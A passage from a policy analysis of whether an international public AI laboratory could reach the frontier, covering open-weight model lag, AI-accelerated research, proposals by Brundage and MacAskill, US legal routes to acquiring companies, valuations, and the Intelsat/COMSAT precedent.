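| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, general ability, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Leading open models, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |

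Private companies made every model in this table. The lag measures the time between one company's release and another's, so it is very little evidence of what a new public body could do. Moonshot and Z.ai already have experienced teams, working code and earlier models to build on. A laboratory would have to create all of these first, and the open-weight lag does not include the time that would take.

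The measure also leaves out models that companies have not released. Raschka cautions that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin discussed the company's Gemini 4 Argon model in October. He said that Google would be several models further on internally by the time people saw the launch video, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026).

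There is also a dispute about how the open developers keep up. American companies and security agencies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If distillation accounts for much of the progress, the open-weight lag partly reflects how quickly developers can copy, and a laboratory run by several governments could hardly copy in breach of companies' terms. Moonshot denies the accusation and credits Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, to its own changes in the model's design. The Chinese commentator She Zongming, in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), notes that K3.1 Pro still improved after Anthropic and others had strengthened their defences. This is some evidence for Moonshot's account, but one release can't settle the dispute.

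A laboratory could still use open models as a starting point. Franzen describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. So Moonshot improved its model considerably in about three months without repeating pretraining. A laboratory could download Kimi and attempt the same for much less than the cost of a new model. It would need Moonshot's skill to get equally good results, and it would depend on foreign companies continuing to publish their weights. Abecassis and colleagues expect national security agencies to push to end such releases as the models become more dangerous.

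### AI that helps to build AI

Frontier companies increasingly use their own models to do AI research. If the best models make research much faster, and these companies have better models internally than outsiders can buy, their lead could grow even if outsiders make no mistakes.

METR's study of Anthropic, summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), supports part of this. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Its estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.

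The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). He or she observes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began to train models to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak to have caused that. Anthropic's acceleration might be the same one-off gain about a year later. If so, it is weak evidence that AI research assistants speed up progress, and a laboratory could hope for the same gain once it learned the method.

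The pretraining figures raise a similar problem. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In their fitted line, loss falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year.

AI assistance is one possible cause of the bend. gw thinks a more ordinary explanation should come first, that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems in early 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small set of data. Broader indices of ability don't show the same bend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open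 AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation for this difference is that models vary in how well they use longer answers. The loss figures show that OpenAI's pretraining recently got much better, but not how much AI contributed to the improvement.

Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI speeds up its own AI development. In October 2026 it published a safety report on its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Brin said the same month that AI development at Google was accelerating and that models had begun to help build their successors. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment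 for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that by late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, was calling this process a major factor in the company's recent gains.

These statements may be compatible. AI could do a large share of the work while overall progress stayed on trend, if each new advance was harder to find. Six weeks is also a long time at the current pace. But the October report relied on an internal index and a count of code changes, while Brin and Kavukcuoglu were publicly describing their company's success. The measured result deserves more weight until Google publishes a newer one.

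If the effect is real and as large as METR's central estimate, a company moving at twice the old pace would turn a six-month lead over a laboratory moving at the old pace into a year's lead within 12 months. The laboratory could narrow this lead by using the best models it could buy, but it would be paying its competitors for research tools while they kept better versions for themselves. It could also lose access suddenly, as Europe did for some weeks in June 2026 when the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off Claude Mythos 5.

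The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones offers a rough test of this fear, and the result so far is mildly reassuring. If AI assistance were already putting the closed companies out of reach, the lag should have grown. Epoch AI put the general lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and Raschka's figure for December is also about three. The AI Security Institute's figure for cybersecurity had fallen from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. However, the companies' unreleased models could hide some growth in the lag, and Chinese developers have AI assistants too. A laboratory would at least need to adopt AI-assisted research from the start and budget for the compute its assistants use. The engineer who leads this work on Gemini says that requests at Google for resources in the later stages of training have begun to shift from raw chips to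 time on Argon.

### Would a laboratory behind the frontier be useful?

Abecassis and colleagues expect even a partnership without the leading model to make its members more productive, strengthen their armed forces and give them more weight in negotiations over AI rules. If it failed completely to reach the frontier, members would still have trained researchers, good datasets and data centres they could use for other things.

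Yet they also write that only "frontier-competitive capabilities" would reduce members' exposure to dependency and weakness, the two dangers that justify the project. They argue against relying on other people's models because a follower needs constant subsidy, while the leaders collect the profits and reinvest them. This argument applies just as well to a public laboratory that is a year behind.

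How much the delay matters depends on what members want. A year-old model may be good enough for a tax office or hospital that needs a dependable system and can't risk a foreign supplier switching it off. It would be less suited to defending computer networks, because an attacker with a newer model can find flaws that the older one misses. Members that want to influence how the most powerful systems behave would also have little leverage, since companies elsewhere would be training those systems.

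A laboratory that failed to reach the frontier would also face cheap competition. Governments can already download a model about three months behind the public frontier and run it on their own computers. If the laboratory's model arrived later than that, it would have to offer something else, which might be a licence that permits military use or a full account of its training that makes it easier to trust. Its main advantage would be continuity. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, a government that relied on Kimi would be left with an ageing model, while members of the partnership would still have the staff and equipment to train another.

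## Could a laboratory take over the companies' staff and assets?

A laboratory that absorbed a frontier company would start with the team, code and current model that a new public body lacks. The company's owners might agree to this, or a government might force them. Nobody has yet written down terms the owners would be likely to accept. Force would be much more effective for obtaining chips and code than for obtaining staff.

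### Brundage's coalition

The most developed voluntary plan comes from Brundage, who had left OpenAI before he wrote it. His coalition would pool capabilities last. He argues that if members shared their best methods first, someone would probably steal the result, and the members would have no agreed plan for controlling it.

In the security stage, members would build very large, very secure data centres. They would also press Nvidia and other chip designers for better protection against theft, which no single company can insist on while chips are scarce. They would aim for the highest of the five security levels that RAND has defined for protecting model weights. Companies might share a site, its guards and government-supplied power while each kept its own chips, so the laboratory would not yet own any of their assets.

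During the safety stage, companies would let rivals' experts look for dangerous flaws in their models. They would merge their safety policies into one plan for when to build more capable systems, and would use AI under human supervision to speed up safety research. Governments and the public would help decide how much risk to accept. Brundage asks, for example, whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would be acceptable for the next tier of capability.

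Actual absorption begins in the third stage. Members could train one model across several of their data centres, assign their engineers to it and combine their trade secrets. They could scale up only one system or a few, so some companies would have to give up their own leading models. The coalition would then share the results, mostly by providing remote access and smaller or weaker models that others could run.

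Companies could enter gradually. One might commit 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. If the share kept tripling, a company's fifth contribution would be 81% of its compute. Brundage would add conditional commitments, which bind a company only once enough others have signed.

This protects a company's compute fairly well, because the company could withdraw its chips if others cheated, but it could not take back a trade secret that its rivals' engineers had already learned. Brundage suggests keeping different groups of secrets apart to limit leaks, though he worries that too much separation would make the project hard for outsiders to trust.

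The commercial terms, which Brundage leaves open, matter most in the third stage. Before giving up its leading model, a company would want to know its share of the laboratory's income, whether it could sell the joint model under its own name, and what it could take if it left. Brundage thinks companies might join anyway, partly to avoid nationalisation. The companies would probably need special permission from governments, since competition law has no exception for safety.

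### OpenAI's promise to assist another project

OpenAI has already promised something close to this. Its 2018 Charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. AGI here means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

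OpenAI once featured the promise prominently. *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited it as part of a structure meant to keep the company's incentives in line with a good outcome. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with that wording, but the company no longer seems to plan around the promise. In April, its chief executive, Altman (2026), set out five principles in *Our principles* that do not include it, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named those five principles as its guide.

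The new principles allow a weaker kind of cooperation. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI could do that while remaining an independent company.

Even if OpenAI honoured the original clause, most proposed laboratories could not trigger it, because the other project must be close to AGI before OpenAI is and a new public body would start well behind. A laboratory that had already absorbed Google DeepMind or Anthropic might qualify. OpenAI would presumably judge whether the project was safety-conscious, and "assisting" could mean anything from lending a few engineers to handing over its model weights.

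### Legal routes

A laboratory could acquire a company's assets in four main ways.

| Route | What the laboratory would get | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The whole company, including its contracts and debts | The board and shareholders |
| Merger | The same, while the former owners keep a stake | The board, shareholders and the laboratory's member governments |
| Licence | Selected weights, code or patents | The company's management |
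| Compulsion | Whatever the home state takes and passes on | The home government, and probably its legislature |

Licensing is the least drastic of these options. In 2024 Microsoft licensed the models of the start-up Inflection and hired most of its staff without buying the company. A laboratory could try the same, although a leading company would have much less reason than Inflection to accept.

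Even a willing American company would need the US government's consent to sell itself to an international body. A committee of US departments reviews foreign purchases of sensitive businesses, and the president can block them.

An international laboratory has no power to seize a company. Its members could promise in a treaty to provide certain assets, but the company's home government would have to take those assets under its own law and then transfer them. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind's parent company, that government is the United States.

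The American law that people mention most often is the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 for the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the president can use it to put government orders ahead of a company's other work, require a company to accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities. Agencies use the first power regularly, but the other two are largely untested. None of the three transfers ownership. The original Act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953.

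The government could probably use the Act to get priority access to a model that a company already sells. It would have a weaker case for demanding a new product, which companies can normally refuse to supply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Anthropic's weights and training code would look more like a new product, because Anthropic does not sell them.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that the government might instead use its allocation power to take so much of the available compute that nobody could do a frontier training run outside its own project. The government would then not need to nationalise the companies. The paper adds that experts dispute whether this could work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

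These limits went untested in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. By the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the threat, according to the legal publication Lawfare, and had instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned its products across the government. The Act may not remain in force, as Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported in September that it would expire in December.

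The president would probably need a new law to take a whole company. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution also requires the government to pay "just compensation" for property it takes, which usually means the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Since a 1984 case involving the chemical company Monsanto, this protection has covered trade secrets, so the government would have to pay for training methods as well as chips.

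A ban on frontier training would cost the government much less than a seizure, because US courts seldom order compensation when a regulation only reduces what a business can earn. Shareholders might lose as much under a ban, but taxpayers would not have to compensate them.

Foreign shareholders would have the same constitutional right to compensation, and some could also claim under an investment treaty. These treaties typically allow a state to expropriate property only for a public purpose, without discrimination and with prompt payment of its full value. An investor who thinks a state has broken these rules can take it to arbitration. Arbitrators usually award money rather than order the state to return the business.

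The United States has agreed to arbitrate such claims from investors in Singapore and South Korea, but not from those in Japan or the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI's Stargate partners SoftBank and MGX are based. An investor might get around this by holding its shares through a country that has a treaty with the United States. Arbitration would add little if the US government had already paid the market price.

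### What the companies would cost

That price is now very high. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) says OpenAI was reportedly raising money at that valuation earlier the same month. Google DeepMind has no separate price because it is part of Alphabet.

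The table below compares the two valuations with some of the largest sums that governments, researchers and companies have proposed. It values a euro at $1.00 to $1.20 and assumes a takeover premium of 30%, which is fairly typical.

| Item | Amount | Share of the two companies' combined value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI at their latest valuations | $2.75 trillion | 100% |
| The same with a 30% premium | $3.6 trillion | 130% |
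| Stargate's announced investment | $500 billion | 18% |
| International Center for Future Generations' proposed laboratory | €30–35 billion | 1–2% |
| European Future AI Lab's opening budget | Just over €1 billion | About 0.04% |

A buyer of Anthropic would recover some of the price by acquiring the company's funds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts these at $131 billion before the listing, which raised another $81 billion. Subtracting both amounts leaves a net price of about $1.3 trillion.

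The buyer would also take on large obligations. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing shows $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably because he includes contracts that are not leases. The laboratory would need much of that compute anyway, but its members would have to keep paying for it.

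Governments would struggle to budget for a purchase because negotiating a treaty could take years, and the price could change greatly in that time. Anthropic was a $380 billion company in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026), so its valuation almost quadrupled in nine months. The November price also came from the sale of only about 5% of the company, and the remaining owners might want more.

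Governments that paid a fair price would in principle receive an asset worth what they had spent, but it would lose much of its value if the laboratory slowed development or gave its models away. Today's valuations depend on the profits that investors expect from ever more capable models.

### Whose consent a sale would need

Anthropic's ownership rules mean that a high enough bid would not be sufficient. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes how the company's October filing divides control:

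- **The seven co-founders** jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide.
- **The Long-Term Benefit Trust** holds another special share, which it uses to elect a majority of the board.
- **Public shareholders** can never have more than 49.9% of the vote between them.
- **Strategic partners**, including Amazon and Google, hold shares with no votes except where the law requires them.

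Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, ordinarily requires the board and then a majority of the votes to approve a merger. Directors elected by the trust would therefore have to support the merger, and the founders' share of the votes could pass or defeat it. When most of the founders cannot agree, that share is cast in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, so public shareholders could decide the outcome only if the founders were divided.

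Neither special share carries any right to the proceeds of a sale, but the founders also hold about 240 million ordinary shares each, worth some $20 billion at the listing price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of this wealth, so a larger bid might sway them less than a good argument about safety.

The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. People with their experience might be more open to a government proposal than an ordinary company board. But they could not settle the matter against the founders' wishes because, as Mowshowitz notes, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

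According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI under an agreement with California's attorney general. A buyer would need the foundation's consent, and the attorney general would probably want to examine the terms. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so the foundation is unlikely to want a sale that the company opposes.

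### Staff can resign

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. The directors had the legal right to replace him, but they could not run the company without its staff.

A government that forced a takeover would face the same problem. The Defense Production Act expressly excludes employment contracts from its power to give orders priority, so the government could not use that power to keep an unwilling engineer at work.

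Matching the companies' pay would be possible but politically awkward. Paying 150 leading researchers $10 million a year each would cost $1.5 billion a year, about a thousandth of Anthropic's market value but more than the European Future AI Lab's whole opening budget. The laboratory would also have to compensate staff for company shares they had not yet fully earned and would lose by leaving. Some researchers have already made enough money to accept lower pay, but they can also afford to retire.

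Security clearance and nationality rules could exclude many of the people the laboratory most needed. The US government normally clears only its own citizens for secret work, but the American AI industry relies heavily on immigrants. An international laboratory would need its members to accept one another's vetting. Brundage would reduce the problem by securing the model weights without making the whole project secret, so outside scientists could study the models through controlled interfaces or on site. MAGIC's monitoring and prison terms for leaks would probably deter more recruits.

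Researchers' **willingness** to join would depend partly on the laboratory's purpose. Those who dislike commercial pressure might welcome a public employer. Others might refuse if member governments could use the models for weapons, the issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Brundage has not decided whether his coalition should exclude military work, a question he calls one of the hardest parts of the plan.

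The International Science and Technology Center, the body for former Soviet weapons scientists, is a partial precedent. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to create it, and it mostly paid the scientists at the institutes where they already worked. Their wages had collapsed, so modest grants could help them considerably. Rich companies compete to hire AI researchers, so the precedent would be more relevant if a ban had closed those companies' frontier projects. The laboratory might still pay teams where they already work, since some good researchers would refuse to move.

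### What a merger would gain and lose

Brundage and MAGIC's supporters see the main benefit as having time to slow down when safety work falls behind. Anthropic's filing supports their view that competing companies cannot easily do this. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

However, the laboratory would gain this time only if it absorbed most of the leading developers. If it bought Anthropic and OpenAI for $2.75 trillion, it would still compete with Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies. Pooling staff and compute might extend the three-month lead over the best Chinese open model, but at first the laboratory could not pause for much longer than three months without losing its lead.

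The companies would prefer to slow down by agreement. At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for developers to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic would also slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. An agreement that held would deliver much of the benefit of a merger at a tiny fraction of the price, but it would be harder to enforce because every company would keep its own chips, secrets and reasons to cheat.

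Merging the companies would also remove rivals who might notice each other's mistakes. Brundage's safety stage depends on companies testing one another's models, but after the third stage many of those testers would be colleagues working on the same system. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends giving each approach to safety its own team, since nobody knows which will succeed. That would preserve some variety, but one management would still control every team's budget and could end research that an independent company would have continued.

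The most serious objection is that a merger would put too much power in one place. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". OpenAI benefits from that argument, but Brundage, who favours merging, shares the worry. He proposes keeping the technology together while spreading decisions about it widely. The more important a decision, the more groups would have to approve it, and the public would help set the rules for how the AI behaves. He also suggests choosing some decision-makers at random, so that a company or country with a secret project could not use its votes to delay everyone else.

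Brundage points out that CERN and electricity utilities already combine central facilities with outside control. But a laboratory with far better AI than anyone else might be able to use it to overpower the governments that oversee it, which neither CERN nor a utility could do with what it produces. The country that hosted the data centres could also seize the weights, whatever the voting rules were. This is not a remote possibility, given that the US government threatened to compel Anthropic in February 2026 and cut Europe off from Claude Mythos 5 in June.

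Members could reduce the risk by spreading the data centres across several countries and encrypting the weights so that no government could run the model alone. This would require chips that are more secure than those companies can use at frontier scale today, which is a good reason to start with the first stage of Brundage's plan even if the later stages never happen.

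## How would it work if the laboratory hired companies to build its models?

The laboratory would pay one or more frontier companies to train a model, which it would own. Member governments would not have to buy a trillion-dollar company or persuade its engineers to change employer. The main precedent is the satellite organisation Intelsat. The most detailed plan for a laboratory of this kind copies Intelsat's design.

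### How Intelsat used companies

In 1962 the US Congress created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to work with other countries on a global satellite system. Telephone and telegraph companies, known as carriers, held half its shares and the public held the other half. Six of its 15 directors represented the carriers, six represented the public, and the US president appointed the remaining three. US law barred foreigners from the board and limited them to a tenth of the shares.

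In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements to found Intelsat. The members owned the satellites jointly, in proportion to their investments. They made COMSAT their manager, and COMSAT awarded contracts to manufacturers after competitive bidding. An article from COMARA (2025), an association of COMSAT's former staff, names Hughes Aircraft, TRW and Ford Aerospace among its suppliers.

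According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Intelsat's members received satellite service, a return on their capital, and free access to all of its inventions and technical data. Their manufacturers could win contracts in proportion to the country's investment, but only if their bids were competitive on price and quality. This mattered to European governments, which hoped to build up their own space industries. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, written before the 1964 talks, listed the chance to compete for such contracts among America's objectives.

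Members voted in proportion to their expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. New members would dilute that share, but the agreements kept it from falling below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes to come from other members. For some of these, including contracts and budgets, that requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia held 8.5% between them, so with their support the United States could eventually approve a contract that every European member opposed. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

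The arrangement worked well technically. Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969. Hughes built Early Bird. According to an interview for the COMSAT History Project, part of Hughes's pay depended on how long the satellite lasted. Intelsat could also change builders without rebuilding its network. Hughes built the second generation of satellites, TRW the third, Hughes the fourth and Ford Aerospace the fifth.

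### What the other members disliked about COMSAT

Intelsat found it much harder to replace its manager, COMSAT, than its manufacturers. COMSAT ran the organisation and also cast America's votes, so it recommended which satellites to buy and then cast the largest vote on its own recommendation. It had to satisfy its shareholders as well as its partners. The US State and Commerce Departments and the Federal Communications Commission also helped direct it, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

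The company's board had a conflict of interest too, because some of its seats belonged to AT&T, the dominant American telephone company and COMSAT's largest customer. Joseph Charyk, COMSAT's first president, told the COMSAT History Project that the carriers' directors stayed out of some discussions about new domestic services. Ted Westfall, another interviewee, had "no question" that their position was a conflict of interest.

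By 1969 Intelsat had 69 members, most of which had joined after the founders set the terms. Negotiations on permanent agreements began that year and took 27 months. Abbott Washburn, the chief US negotiator, describes early Intelsat as "very much a creature of the United States" in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). He says the main dispute in the negotiations was whether and how to make it international.

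Other governments wanted a manager that belonged to the organisation. Canada told the conference that the management body should be an "integral part" of Intelsat, according to the *Statements of Committee I of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969). Switzerland wanted a permanent organisation with its own legal personality, meaning it could sign contracts and own property in its own name. France had suggested dividing the job, so that COMSAT handled the technical work and an international secretariat handled policy and finance.

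COMSAT's reply shows why its partners were uneasy. Intelsat was legally a joint venture, so it usually acted through its manager, COMSAT, which even filed some patent applications for Intelsat's inventions under its own name. In a memorandum collected in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, COMSAT argued that Intelsat did not need legal personality. COMSAT may have been right about the law, but it also warned that the change could cost it perhaps several million dollars a year in tax, so it was advising on a reform that could reduce its own profits. It admitted that some partners wanted the reform so they could depend less on COMSAT.

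COMSAT also helped to negotiate its own future. Washburn recalls that the company had representatives on the American delegation and that one of them, John Johnson, fought hard for it. Before the talks, the State Department officials Stephen Doyle and William Miller considered what the United States might get for giving up its veto. One option they raised in *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a set of internal papers from 1968, was a guarantee that COMSAT would remain manager for a fixed number of years.

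The final settlement was close to this. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's vote at 40% and gave COMSAT a six-year contract to continue technical management. An international director general took office at the end of 1976, and Intelsat's own executive replaced COMSAT as manager in 1979, 15 years after the members first gave the company the job.

Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables, and the United States allowed private competitors from 1984. Gleason told Congress in *International Satellite Communications and the International Satellite Organizations, INTELSAT and Inmarsat* that by 1997 the US government wanted to restructure Intelsat to increase competition. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

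### How AI differs from satellites

Forethought lists four differences between communications satellites and AGI.

| Difference | Satellites | AGI | Likely effect on an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the benefits | A market of about $23 billion today | An AI market already above $600 billion, with far more to come | Easier to reach, but sharing the gains matters more |
| Military use | Significant, though armed forces built separate systems | Probably much greater | Harder, so membership may have to be narrow |
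| Government involvement | The US government developed much of the technology and controlled every launcher | Companies lead development and own almost all the chips | Harder, unless governments quickly hire experts |
| Dependence on allies | The US needed radio frequencies and ground stations | The US needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories | More attractive to both sides, but perhaps slower to negotiate |

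Forethought thinks the Intelsat model still works despite these differences, and that some of them strengthen the case for it. This is plausible for relations between governments, but less so for relations with companies, because the US government had a power over satellite companies that no government yet has over AI developers. In 1965 a presidential memorandum prohibited American launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat. A company could build a rival satellite, but it had no other way to put it into orbit. To get similar power over AI developers, governments would have to restrict chips or training runs by law.

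The companies that built Intelsat's system in the 1960s also gave up much less than a frontier AI company might. Congress had created COMSAT for the purpose, so it had no older business to protect. Hughes could sell satellites to Intelsat and keep selling aircraft electronics to the armed forces. A frontier company that accepted the laboratory's contract might have to hand over its next leading model, the product that most of its value depends on.

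The laboratory would also find it harder to change companies than Intelsat did. A satellite operator can buy its next satellite from a different manufacturer, as long as it works with the same ground stations. AI developers usually carry code, data and lessons from one model to the next, and a new contractor would have to obtain or recreate these.

### Intelsat for AGI, clause by clause

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the plan and its draft treaty for Forethought in January 2026. He wants to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day. He thinks this would bring most of the benefits of an international project and be easier for the United States to accept than equal control.

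**Members.** The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. So could companies with a market value above $1 trillion, although another clause seems to let any company or individual buy equity. Anthropic was below that threshold when MacAskill published the plan but has since passed it.

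Under the draft's one-sentence management clause, the laboratory "contracts one or more companies to develop AGI". MacAskill suggests Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The draft puts no manager like COMSAT between the owners and the builder. This avoids a manager with divided loyalties, but COMSAT also employed engineers who could write a specification and judge whether a manufacturer had met it. Without such engineers on its own staff, the laboratory would have to accept the contractor's word.

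**Larger training runs.** The laboratory would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill wants the laboratory to be far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments, and hopes the extra compute would attract companies. If frontier training compute kept growing four- to fivefold each year, other developers would take eight to ten months to match a threefold increase and 17 to 20 months to match a tenfold one. The laboratory could pause for roughly that long, or less if a rival had better methods.

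The cost is very uncertain. If the leading run cost $6.6 billion in 2028, as Abecassis and colleagues project, the laboratory's runs, at three to ten times the size, would cost $20 billion to $66 billion. MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, in which case the laboratory's would cost $3 trillion to $10 trillion. He doubts that governments would spend so much on one project, so he wants it to start soon.

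The laboratory would own the intellectual property from its work, including the models. The draft does not cover methods the contractor had already developed for its own models. If the company used those methods to train the laboratory's model, it could claim them as trade secrets. The draft also omits Intelsat's promise of free access to inventions and technical data. Members would share profits and influence decisions, but they might never learn how to build the model they had paid for.

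**Other companies' models.** Member countries would allow training above 10²⁷ FLOP only with the laboratory's approval, and the laboratory could change this threshold as methods improved. Members would also accept oversight to check that each new model could not do much to automate AI research. MacAskill's summary describes a stricter rule, under which members would ban all frontier training outside the project. Either rule would bind governments, which would then have to pass laws to bind companies.

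The draft's version could leave companies with useful business. In related work, Forethought argues that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and should encourage others, such as forecasting. This might also win industry support. But companies already use the same general coding models to write ordinary software and to speed up their own research. If developers cannot separate these abilities, the laboratory would have to refuse most models companies want to sell.

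Companies and individuals could hold equity in the laboratory, but their shares would carry no votes, and only countries could sit on the board of governors. A company could therefore invest in the laboratory and build its model, yet have no formal say in how members used the model. The company would still have influence as a supplier, because the laboratory could not easily replace it.

The treaty would be temporary, like Intelsat's first agreements. Members would replace it within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members used their renegotiation to remove COMSAT from management while the satellite industry was still young. This laboratory's members might not renegotiate until several years after its contractor had built AGI, when replacing the contractor would matter much less.

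### Could the United States choose the contractor alone?

The draft would require a two-thirds majority to choose a contractor or to pass intellectual property to a company. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and whether it would need its allies' votes to reach that majority depends on how the laboratory counts non-voting shares.

The other eight founders would hold 15% of the equity between them. The laboratory would reserve 10% for countries "in good standing", meaning non-members that had neither attacked members nor trained models above the limit without permission. It would sell the last 23% in stages to countries, companies and individuals.

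The calculation below uses these percentages but is not Forethought's own. It assumes that the laboratory counts only voting shares and that exactly two-thirds is enough. If *n* is the percentage of equity without votes, the US share of the vote is 52 ÷ (100 − *n*). This reaches two-thirds when *n* is 22, so at least 22% of the equity must be without votes.

| Who holds the equity | Equity that can vote | US share of votes | Could the US reach two-thirds alone? |
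|---|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all 23% | 100% | 52.0% | No |
| Companies and individuals hold 10%, countries buy the rest | 90% | 57.8% | No |
| Companies and individuals hold 22%, countries buy the rest | 78% | 66.7% | Yes, exactly |
| Companies and individuals buy all 23% | 77% | 67.5% | Yes |
| Nobody has yet bought any of the 23% | 77% | 67.5% | Yes |
| As above, and countries in good standing cannot vote | 67% | 77.6% | Yes |

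The last two rows matter most, because members would choose their first contractor near the start, perhaps before selling any equity. The United States might then be able to make the choice alone. Countries in good standing probably could not vote, because the treaty text offers them a share of the profits but gives only members influence over decisions.

Under one reading, the United States would need no other country's support to approve a contract. If all equity counted instead, including shares without votes, it would need another 14.7 percentage points, and the other eight founders together hold 15. If no other country could vote and those eight divided their equity equally, any one of them, such as New Zealand, could block a contract.

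MacAskill's summary includes a safeguard that would prevent the first of these outcomes. Major decisions would also need agreement from two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), so the United States would have to persuade five others. The draft treaty omits this rule. Drafters could restore it, or copy Intelsat and require America's votes plus a fixed percentage from other members. Intelsat's rule did not depend on how many shares were privately owned.

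Even with that safeguard, the allies could not appoint a contractor against America's wishes, because they and all other countries together could never have more than 48% of the vote. The draft also omits several matters that affect companies from its list of major decisions, so a simple majority could settle them.

| Decision | Majority required | Could the US decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
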